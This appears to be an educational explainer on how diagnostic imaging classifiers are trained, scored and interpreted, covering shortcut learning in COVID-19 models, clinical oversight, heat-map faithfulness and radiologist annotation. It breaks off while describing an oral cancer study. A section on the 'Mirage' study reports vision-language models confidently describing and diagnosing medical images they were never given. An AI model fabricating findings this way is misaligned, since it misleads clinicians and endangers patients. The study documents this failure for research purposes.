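# Medical experts in the training and interpretation of diagnostic imaging models

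## How an imaging classifier is trained and where a clinician can take part

An imaging classifier is a computer model that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray or a scan, and gives a probability for each finding or disease on a fixed list. A finding is an abnormality visible in the image, such as a fracture, a lung nodule or a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Developers build these models from large collections of images for which somebody already knows the answer. Clinicians may supply those answers, mark where in the image a finding lies, correct the model as it learns, test it, and later read its output alongside a patient's image. A model can also reach high scores without any involvement from clinicians, but how much those scores mean depends on how training works.

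### One chest X-ray, from pixels to probabilities

To a computer, a chest X-ray of a patient with a pleural effusion is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The X-ray comes with a list of labels, one for each finding the model should recognise. A label is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. In this example, the label for effusion is 1 and, for simplicity, all the others are 0.

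The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a common method. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs 15 probabilities, 14 for the findings in a public collection of chest X-rays and one for COVID-19.

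Early in training those probabilities are poor. Suppose the network gives our X-ray a probability of 0.10 for effusion. The loss is a number that expresses how wrong this is. For a label y and a probability p, the usual choice (binary cross-entropy) is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1, so the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. A probability of 0.80 would have given a loss of only 0.22, and a confidently wrong 0.01 would have given 4.61. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves it a small step that way. DeGrave and colleagues did this for 16 images at a time and went through their training set 30 times, which took about five hours.

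The loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability, not on where in the image the evidence lies. A network that outputs 0.80 because of fluid at the base of the lung has the same loss as one that outputs 0.80 because of a mark in the corner of the film, so training does not favor either.

A network can also memorise its training images, so developers hold some images back from training. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and a validation set to decide which version of the model to keep, and they don't use the test set until the end. DeGrave and colleagues kept all the X-rays of any one patient in the same set, because images of the same chest look alike and splitting them between sets would make the test too easy. A test is internal if the held-back images come from the same source as the training data, and external if they come from somewhere else, ideally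 another hospital. External tests were uncommon among early COVID-19 models. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered 23 studies that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays or CT scans. All 23 had an internal test, but only seven had an external one, including one of the 11 that used chest X-rays.

### How developers score a classifier

To turn a probability into a yes or no, somebody has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5. Each test image then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). *Elbow trauma in children* tested its better model on an external set of 59 patients with an abnormal elbow X-ray and 61 with a normal one. The model produced 50 TP, 9 FN, 12 FP and 49 TN. The third column below gives the usual measures for those counts. The last column shows what they would be if the same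 model, with the same error rates, were used in a clinic that sees ten times as many normal elbows.

| Measure | Formula | 59 abnormal, 61 normal | 59 abnormal, 610 normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.65 | 0.42 |

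Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the model catches, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it correctly calls normal. Neither changes when normal patients become more common, but precision, the share of alarms that are right, falls, and so does F1, which combines precision with sensitivity. MCC uses the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. Cuocolo (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, therefore recommends that developers calculate precision, F1 and MCC for the population in which a hospital will use the model, and read sensitivity and specificity alongside them.

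AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three X-rays with an effusion, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two without. There are six ways to pair an X-ray with an effusion with one without, and the X-ray with the effusion has the higher probability in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold the developers picked. For pleural effusion, the trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* reports an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.70, which means the model flags 30 of every 100 patients with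 no effusion.

The remaining measure, Dice overlap, shows how closely two regions match, such as the area a clinician outlined and the area a model highlighted. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the clinician's outline of the effusion covers 400 pixels, the model's region covers 600, and they share 300, the Dice overlap is 600/1,000, or 0.6. Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues (2024) report it alongside AUC, F1 and MCC in *Dwarf*, a method for training chest X-ray models on clinicians' markings, because the other three can all be high even when the model highlights the wrong area.

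### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A 2021 COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* documents one of the clearest cases.

Several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy, but there was a problem with the data. Large collections of X-rays from before the pandemic were easy to get and images of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers took all their negative images from one source and all their positive images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, however trivial, therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this setup, using 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital as negatives and 408 images that others had collected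 from scientific papers and websites as positives.

DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-back images from the same sources as the training data, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, so the margin over chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26, or by about half. The university's own news account (Allen School, 2021) reported that accuracy itself fell by half, which overstates the drop. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others was no better. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70, although one research team had published all the Spanish data and one region had supplied it.

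The researchers tested several less troubling explanations. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also remained when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, which addressed the concern that some infected patients have normal-looking lungs.

The researchers then looked at heat maps, which estimate how much each image region contributed to a model's output. Some highlighted the lungs, and some highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the small letters that radiographers place on the film to mark left or right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. To test whether the letters mattered, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from roughly one in a million to one half. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches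 of equal size, and by their statistics only about four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 pictures, multiplied the predicted odds several hundredfold, though the probability in that example stayed below 1 percent.

The networks did detect some real signs of disease. The researchers trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but also altered letters and borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs, though they did not measure the share directly. They base this on the half that disappeared in the external test, plus an unknown part of the rest that came from shortcuts that work in any hospital, such as detecting a patient's sex or the direction of the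 X-ray beam. External tests therefore reveal only some shortcuts, and a network that passes one may still rely on others.

These models probably affected few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", though at least one had been deployed in several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

Later work suggests that it may matter who assembles the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images, which a classifier could use as shortcuts. It found them in the one collection that computer scientists had assembled and in none of the three that medical professionals had curated. Four collections are too few to attribute this result to the curators' profession, and the test covered only those two kinds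 of shortcut.

### Where a clinician can take part

A radiologist could have stepped in at several points before the model learned to treat that letter on the film as a sign of disease. The earliest is the choice of task. DeGrave and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question about COVID-19 with a score for how strongly the X-ray shows it, which a person can judge from the image. The next is labelling, where the meaning of a label depends on its source. A laboratory test establishes whether the patient has the infection, while a radiologist establishes whether the image shows any trace of it. A clinician can also draw a box or an outline around the effusion in our X-ray, adding the location that an ordinary label leaves out.

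During training, a clinician can review the model's output, correct its mistakes and return the corrections for another round. The clinician can also judge the model's explanations. Any radiologist would object to a heat map that highlighted the letter L on an X-ray, but finding other problems may require checking many images. Janizek told the Allen School that the system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and reveal its problems only over many. Testing is the clinician's last chance to take part before release. Cuocolo asks for an independent evaluation that fits the clinical setting, with measures chosen from knowledge of the field.

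After a hospital installs the model, clinicians can still take part in two ways. They can review its output for a particular patient and accept or reject it, and they can monitor its errors over months, as scanners and patients change. In consensus statements reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*, members of the European Society of Radiology recommend that providers supply baseline accuracy figures. Hospitals need this baseline to tell whether the model's performance has changed.

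### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

In its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, the European Commission names three approaches to human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. For example, a radiologist opens our X-ray, sees the model's 0.80 for effusion, and signs the report or changes it. With a human on the loop, the model works through the images on its own while a radiologist supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command decides whether to use the model at all, for which patients, and when to switch it off. The head of a radiology department could do this without looking at any of the X-rays.

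The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to both the use of a model and its training. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who validate, refine or override a model's recommendations, which happens in use. It also includes active learning among its models of interaction. Active learning is a training technique in which the software selects the images that would be most useful for a person to label.

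"Human out of the loop" can mean that clinicians are absent from a model's development or from its use. Luo and colleagues use the phrase in the first sense, and their remedy is to train the model on clinicians' markings. Elsewhere it means that a model's result for an X-ray stands without any clinician looking at the image. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a model trained on thousands of outlines drawn by radiologists can still run with nobody checking it, and a radiologist can be responsible for every report even if no clinician helped build the model.

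A clinician can also be present without making any difference. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves decisions, from symbolic oversight, which is a formality. People may lack the authority to overrule a system, or have it but fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. They may also feel less expert than the software, or accept its output because a machine produced it, which is called automation bias. The decision is then in effect automatic, even if a person signs it.

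Most of this depends on arrangements outside the clinician's control. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options the person has, what data they can see, whether they have enough time, and what liability they carry. In our X-ray example, a radiologist is in a position to catch a false 0.80 if they can see the image, the earlier films and the patient's history, and can change the report freely. A radiologist who gets a list of results, a few seconds for each and a "confirm" button is not in that position, even though a flow chart would show a human in the loop in both workflows. The EDPS advises organisations that deploy a system to treat it as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design the oversight accordingly.

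## What heat maps and attention maps show about a model

Heat maps, which helped DeGrave and colleagues notice the letters on the X-ray film, usually appear as colored overlays on the image. Developers often show one beside each prediction so that a clinician can check which parts of the image the model relied on. Software computes the map in a separate step, and different methods can give different maps for the same model and the same X-ray.

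### Grad-CAM step by step

The usual method for chest X-rays comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016). They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to detect patterns. The last convolutional layer produces coarse grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The network in Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria's *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

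To make a map for pleural effusion, the software starts from the network's effusion score y, the number that the network then converts into a probability. For every cell of every feature map Aᵏ, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast y changes as the value in that cell rises. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map to get one weight per feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

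The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (an operation called ReLU), so that only evidence for the finding remains:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose there are two feature maps, each with four cells. The gradients average 0.5 for the first map and −0.2 for the second, so those are their weights.

| Cell | A¹ | Gradient for A¹ | A² | Gradient for A² | 0.5A¹ − 0.2A² | Heat map |
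|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower left | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The software stretches this small grid to the size of the X-ray and colors it, which gives one bright patch at the lower right. Grad-CAM can highlight the base of a lung, but the grid is too coarse to show the edge of a small nodule.

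In some networks, including the convolutional one that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. The values in the heat map, before ReLU is applied, then add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heat map shows the same evidence spread over the image, so it isn't an independent check on the score.

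### Attention maps in models that read disease names

Transformers work differently. They cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Some models also take the name of a disease as text and use cross-attention to link it to the image. The model derives a query vector q from the words "pleural effusion" and a key vector kⱼ from each patch j, and gives each patch a weight:

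wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. If q·k/√d is 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four patches, the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The model mixes the contents of the patches in those proportions and computes its output from the mixture. An attention map shows each weight on its patch.

A model has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, so an attention map depends on which ones researchers choose to draw. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, took the weights that link the last piece of text to 256 image patches and averaged them over layers 10 to 20.

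Attention maps and Grad-CAM can disagree because they measure different things. Attention weights always sum to 1, so some patches look relatively important even when the X-ray shows no effusion. A weight also measures how much of a patch enters the mixture, but not what later layers do with it. Suppose patch A has a weight of 0.7 but its content adds nothing to the effusion score, while patch B has a weight of 0.3 and its content would add 5 at full weight. A contributes 0 and B contributes 1.5, so the attention map peaks on A even though the whole score comes from B. Grad-CAM uses gradients to account for the effect on the score.

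Developers can also apply Grad-CAM to a transformer by arranging its patch tokens back into a grid, as *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) does. By the late layers, however, each token contains information from other patches, so a bright cell may not mark where the evidence was. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much of each map's highlighting fell on the chest and found that, for their transformer, Grad-CAM agreed poorly with the methods LIME and SHAP (correlations of 0.08 to 0.22).

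### Whether the map hits the lesion and whether the output depends on it

A map can be right in two senses. It is aligned with annotations if it highlights the region a clinician marked, and faithful if it shows what the model's output depends on.

Suppose the model gives the earlier X-ray an effusion probability of 0.80, and the heat map highlights the fluid. Covering the fluid with gray lowers the probability only to 0.78, but restoring the fluid and covering the letter L in the corner lowers it to 0.15. The map has excellent alignment but is unfaithful, because the model's output depends mainly on the letter. A map that highlighted the letter instead would be faithful despite having no alignment, and it would show the developer what to fix.

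A heat map can also match a finding's location simply because the finding is usually in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the highlighted area of each map, then moved the box, without resizing it, to a shifted, random or central position. If the moved box scores as well as the original, the map's position has added nothing. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box scored 100 percent, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Grad-CAM and its predecessor beat the moved boxes on only two of eight findings in one collection of X-rays, and on two to four of seven in another. Three radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven findings, which shows that the test can be passed.

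Researchers test a map's faithfulness by changing part of the image and checking whether the model's output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 everyday photographs and compared the resulting changes in the model's score with Grad-CAM's maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all patches in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.254. This was higher than for the earlier methods they compared, but still weak.

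### The tests of 2018 to 2022

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

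Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed when the model's weights were random. Guided Backpropagation produces sharp, detailed pictures, but they barely changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had recommended it for its detail, and the 54 people in their experiment had used it to tell a better network from a worse one. How convincing a map looks to people is evidently a poor guide to whether it reflects what the model learned.

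Whether a particular method is reliable is less settled than the need to test it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, so whether a method passes depends partly on the task.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020, journal version 2021), Arun and colleagues applied these checks to medical images. They tested whether the maps from eight methods overlapped with marked abnormalities, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar when the network was retrained or replaced with one of a different design. Every method failed at least one test. Five of the eight failed the random-weights test on one dataset, and two failed it on the other. Networks trained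 specifically to find abnormalities located them better than the maps did, and Arun and colleagues recommend using those networks when clinicians need to know the location.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that heat maps located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses their benchmark, radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford, and three other radiologists then marked the same images. A hit is counted when the brightest point of the heat map, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, falls inside the reference outline.

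Chapagai and colleagues recently tested newly trained networks on 520 findings from this benchmark. The radiologists located 89 percent of the findings, compared with 57.5 percent for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network and 38 percent for Grad-CAM on a transformer. Both networks had passed the random-weights test, so passing it shows little more than that a map depends on the model.

### Tests on vision-language models

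A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked several of these models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, covered each image patch in turn, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with the attention map. The correlations were between −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and −0.12 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, so patches that received more attention had a slight tendency to matter less to the answer.

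For LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, the correlation between the attention map and the effects of covering image patches was 0.14. But those effects were close to zero, and the model gave the same answers from the text alone 99.1 percent of the time. The correlation is therefore little evidence that the map shows which parts of the image affected its answers.

These correlations are small, and on a second dataset the MedGemma figures were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed their tests of overlap with radiologists' outlines, which they take as proof that the tests work. But the brightest point of one classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline in only 37.5 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best method for MedGemma. The evidence that attention fails to track what matters is therefore stronger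 than the evidence that classifiers' heat maps are much better.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested alignment and faithfulness together. They started with X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around a finding and asked six models whether the finding was present. They included a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image. In those 3,940 cases, the answer demonstrably depended on the boxed region, so a faithful map should highlight that region.

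None of the 11 existing methods did so reliably. For direct answers, the highest average overlap (the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover) was 39 percent on one dataset, 23 percent on another and 14 percent on the third. The first two figures overstate how well the method behind them performed. It captured practically all of the expert's box on both datasets, but only 39 and 23 percent of what it highlighted lay inside the box, as would happen if it highlighted almost the entire image.

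Xiong and colleagues propose an alternative, MedFocus, which blanks out named parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Its overlap was 54, 33 and 15 percent on the same three datasets. The largest gain came on the dataset that supplied its list of anatomical regions, and the gain on the third was about one percentage point. Directly measuring how much the answer depends on each region seems to help, but mostly when the finding fills a whole region.

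### Finding a faulty model and checking a single patient

The strongest argument for heat maps is that they help developers find faults they hadn't thought to look for. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs and found that it classified only 82 percent of new images correctly. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. The researchers checked the training images and found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they balanced the set without making it larger, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90 percent. DeGrave and colleagues also started with heat maps, then tested what the maps suggested by swapping letters between X-rays. In both cases the researchers needed the map only for an idea, which they could test by other means.

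Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations computed after a prediction can't guarantee that the prediction is right for a particular patient, and may give false reassurance. A heat map or attention map highlights a location but doesn't explain why the model responded to it. If the map highlights the base of a lung, the model may have responded to fluid, a tube or the patient's position, but a clinician who sees fluid there will naturally assume it was the fluid.

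Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps could at least be used to flag individual errors. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer at one American hospital, then ran both on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms, so the test included many errors. They calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For example, a map with 80 percent of its highlighting in a chest region that fills half of the image scores 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

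The convolutional network's maps had typical scores of about 1.6 whether the flag was right or wrong. The score's AUC for telling right flags from wrong ones was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, so only the Hanoi figure was clearly better than chance. The model's confidence did better, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.69. A warning system that combined confidence with the map was barely better than confidence alone, and in Hanoi it was worse, because the relationship between maps and errors there was the reverse of that at the training hospital. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced false alarms from 57 to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the most chest-centered maps reduced them only to 50 percent.

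This supports Ghassemi and colleagues, but the score only measures whether the highlighting is on the chest, and a radiologist would also notice a map on the wrong lung. Chapagai and colleagues did not test radiologists, and the effect of explanations on doctors' decisions is covered later. Still, their results show that a map in a plausible place is weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

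Research papers don't always keep these uses separate. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) say in the abstract of *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* that they did not treat Grad-CAM maps as causal explanations. They later write that the maps let them verify that the model focuses on relevant parts of the cell rather than on artifacts, a claim that would need a test of faithfulness.

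### Explanations in words and the mirage study

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in a sentence, for example by describing fluid that blunts the lower corner of the left lung. This seems to give the reason that a heat map leaves out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested whether models need an image to write such descriptions.

Researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to AI models with no image and no hint that one was missing. They counted an answer as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those developers commonly use in evaluations, most models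 did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a nonexistent chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common in total and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails in a hospital, the model could produce a confident report on an image it never received.

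Mirages also cast doubt on test scores. Four models, tested on six sets of questions about images and videos, kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average when the researchers withheld the visual material. That figure includes lucky guesses. On the yes-or-no radiology questions in one set, random guessing is right half the time, so a model that is 75 percent accurate with the images would keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing.

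In a second experiment, whose result is harder to explain by luck, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the text of more than 570,000 chest X-ray questions with their answers. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, and some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. This shows that many answers could be inferred from the wording of the questions, and that a model can write a convincing description of an X-ray without access to the image. The result is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better, because the radiologists had not practiced on half a million similar questions.

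Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. It is harder to establish whether mirages also occur when an image is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such mirages in two models' internal activity. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave it in similar words with and without the image. Using the models' activity while the image was present, a simple classifier recognised such answers in 72 to 75 percent of radiology cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false image the model forms internally, but they leave testing these causes to later work. Their label is also imperfect, because a model that used the image could still reach the answer it would have given without it.

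Asadi and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a run without the images. They compared two ways of doing this with GPT-5.1. On most types of question, the model scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Developers who tell a model that the image is missing will therefore fail to find some of the questions it can answer without one.

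## How a clinician's knowledge is recorded for training

A heat map can show that a model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. To correct the model, developers need a record of the right part, which only some recording methods provide. A clinician may list the findings in an image, draw around them, correct a model's heat map, or read the X-ray as usual while a camera tracks their eyes. These methods take different amounts of the clinician's time, and each leaves out something the clinician knows.

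### Labels for the whole image

The simplest record is a list of labels for the whole image. In most large collections, software produced these labels from radiologists' written reports, without anyone looking at the images. It searched the reports for words such as "effusion" and worked out whether each report confirmed the finding or ruled it out. This takes no extra time from clinicians, and one American collection, MIMIC-CXR, has labels for 377,110 images. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, warn that such software makes many errors. Its accuracy also varies by finding. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2022), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, improved one of these programs with a radiologist's help. It then detected 97 percent of pleural abnormalities in a set of dictated reports, but only half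 of the lung nodules and masses.

Clinicians who label the images themselves can also record how sure they are. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), radiologists graded each condition in 332 X-rays on a five-point scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present", and rated the severity of those they considered present. The researchers enrolled four radiologists but kept only the two who contributed more than five annotations. Clinicians may not have time even for a task that needs only a few clicks per condition.

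A graded label of this kind preserves the radiologist's doubt about an effusion, but not where in the image they saw it.

### Boxes and outlines in VinDr-CXR and ChestX-Det

To record where a finding is, a clinician chooses its name from a list and drags a rectangle around it, which saves the name and the coordinates of two corners. Seventeen radiologists with at least eight years' experience annotated VinDr-CXR, a public collection of 18,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, in this way. They drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding and used six labels for the whole image, such as pneumonia or "no finding". They didn't see the patients' clinical information, so the boxes record what a radiologist can tell from the image alone.

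Three radiologists independently marked each of the 15,000 training images. Nobody settled their disagreements, and the published file contains all three sets of boxes with a code for each reader. For the 3,000 test images, three radiologists again worked independently, then two colleagues with more experience reviewed their marks and discussed the disagreements until they agreed on a final version. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the time per image, but the initial marking alone required 54,000 readings. At one minute each, that would be 900 hours.

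Three of the 17 radiologists drew most of the boxes. *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that these three annotated 3,315 of 3,516 abnormal training images, or 94 percent. A model trained on these boxes therefore learns mostly from the annotation habits of three radiologists.

The procedure may also affect which findings end up in the data. Interstitial lung disease is marked on 1.0 percent of the training images, which were labeled by majority vote, and 7.4 percent of the test images, which were labeled by consensus. A vote among three readers removes a finding that only one of them noticed, while a senior reviewer can keep it. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two sets also contain different patients (the median age was 44 in one and 32 in the other, where known), and an enlarged aorta was twice as common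 in the training set.

ChestX-Det instead uses a judge to decide the final annotations. For *ChestX-Det10*, the first version, Liu, Lian and Yu (2020) selected 3,543 images from the American collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used for their negative X-rays. Two radiologists independently drew boxes around ten kinds of finding. The judge, a third radiologist and the most experienced of the three, selected from their boxes and added any findings that both had missed. *A Structure-Aware Relation Network for Thoracic Diseases Detection and Segmentation* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the collection to 13 findings and added outlines, with a judge who had more than 15 years' experience. Using a judge gives developers one set of annotations per image but removes the record of where the first two radiologists disagreed. Liu and colleagues call the result a "gold standard" but warn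 that it may still contain subjective variation.

An outline is more precise than a box, which also encloses healthy tissue. An effusion that fills a triangular corner at the base of the lung covers only half of the smallest box around it. If developers treat the whole box as evidence of disease, the model learns to treat the other half as evidence too. An outline avoids most of this error, but the clinician has to trace the edge of the finding instead of marking two corners, and the edge of a hazy patch may not be clear. Neither a box nor an outline records why the radiologist thought the region was abnormal.

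### When radiologists mark different places

In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured disagreement by asking five chest radiologists to read the same 59 X-rays and later another 50. The radiologists drew a box around the lungs and heart in each. The average overlap between two radiologists' boxes (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) was 0.92. This is close agreement, but lungs and hearts are large and always present.

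The radiologists' agreement on which findings were present was relatively low, though similar to that in other studies of chest X-rays. After the first round, they met to discuss the cases with the worst agreement, simplified the list of findings and received written instructions. Radiologists can also disagree about where a finding is, even when its presence is not in question. In the Stanford benchmark, the points radiologists marked fell outside their colleagues' outlines for 11 percent of findings.

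Suppose two radiologists each draw a box of 100 by 100 pixels around the same effusion, and one box is 25 pixels lower and 25 pixels further right than the other. The boxes share 5,625 of the 14,375 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.39. A model that reproduced one radiologist's box exactly would score only 0.39 against the other's, so a low score may partly reflect which radiologist drew the reference box.

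The effect on training can be worse. If developers treat the first radiologist's box as the truth, 44 percent of the second radiologist's box counts as healthy tissue, and a training method that penalises attention outside the first box will discourage the model from using that area. Findings that the first radiologist missed also count as healthy. Such misses are likely to be common. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which experts missed 30 to 40 percent of clinically significant findings on chest X-rays of patients with known disease.

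Combining several readers' boxes helps, but the result depends on the rule for combining them. For a test set made from VinDr-CXR images, Vutukuri and colleagues merged boxes whose overlap was at least 0.3. Under this rule, the two boxes in the example would become one. Merging prevents a single effusion from being counted several times, but the merged box no longer shows how much the readers' boxes differed. If developers keep every reader's box, they can give more weight to the area that all three readers marked than to the area that only one marked.

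### Edited heat maps and the oral cancer study

A clinician can also start from the model's own heat map and correct it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Interpretable and Reliable Oral Cancer Classifier with Attention Mechanism*, using 2,040 photographs of the mouth from clinics in India. Normal tissue or benign lesions appeared in 978 of them, and the other 1,062 were "suspicious", meaning they showed cancer or lesions that could become cancer.

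Software computes a Grad-CAM map after the prediction, so editing that map changes nothing. The network used by Song and colleagues instead draws an attention map halfway through its calculation and multiplies its feature maps by it:

new feature value = old feature value × attention value

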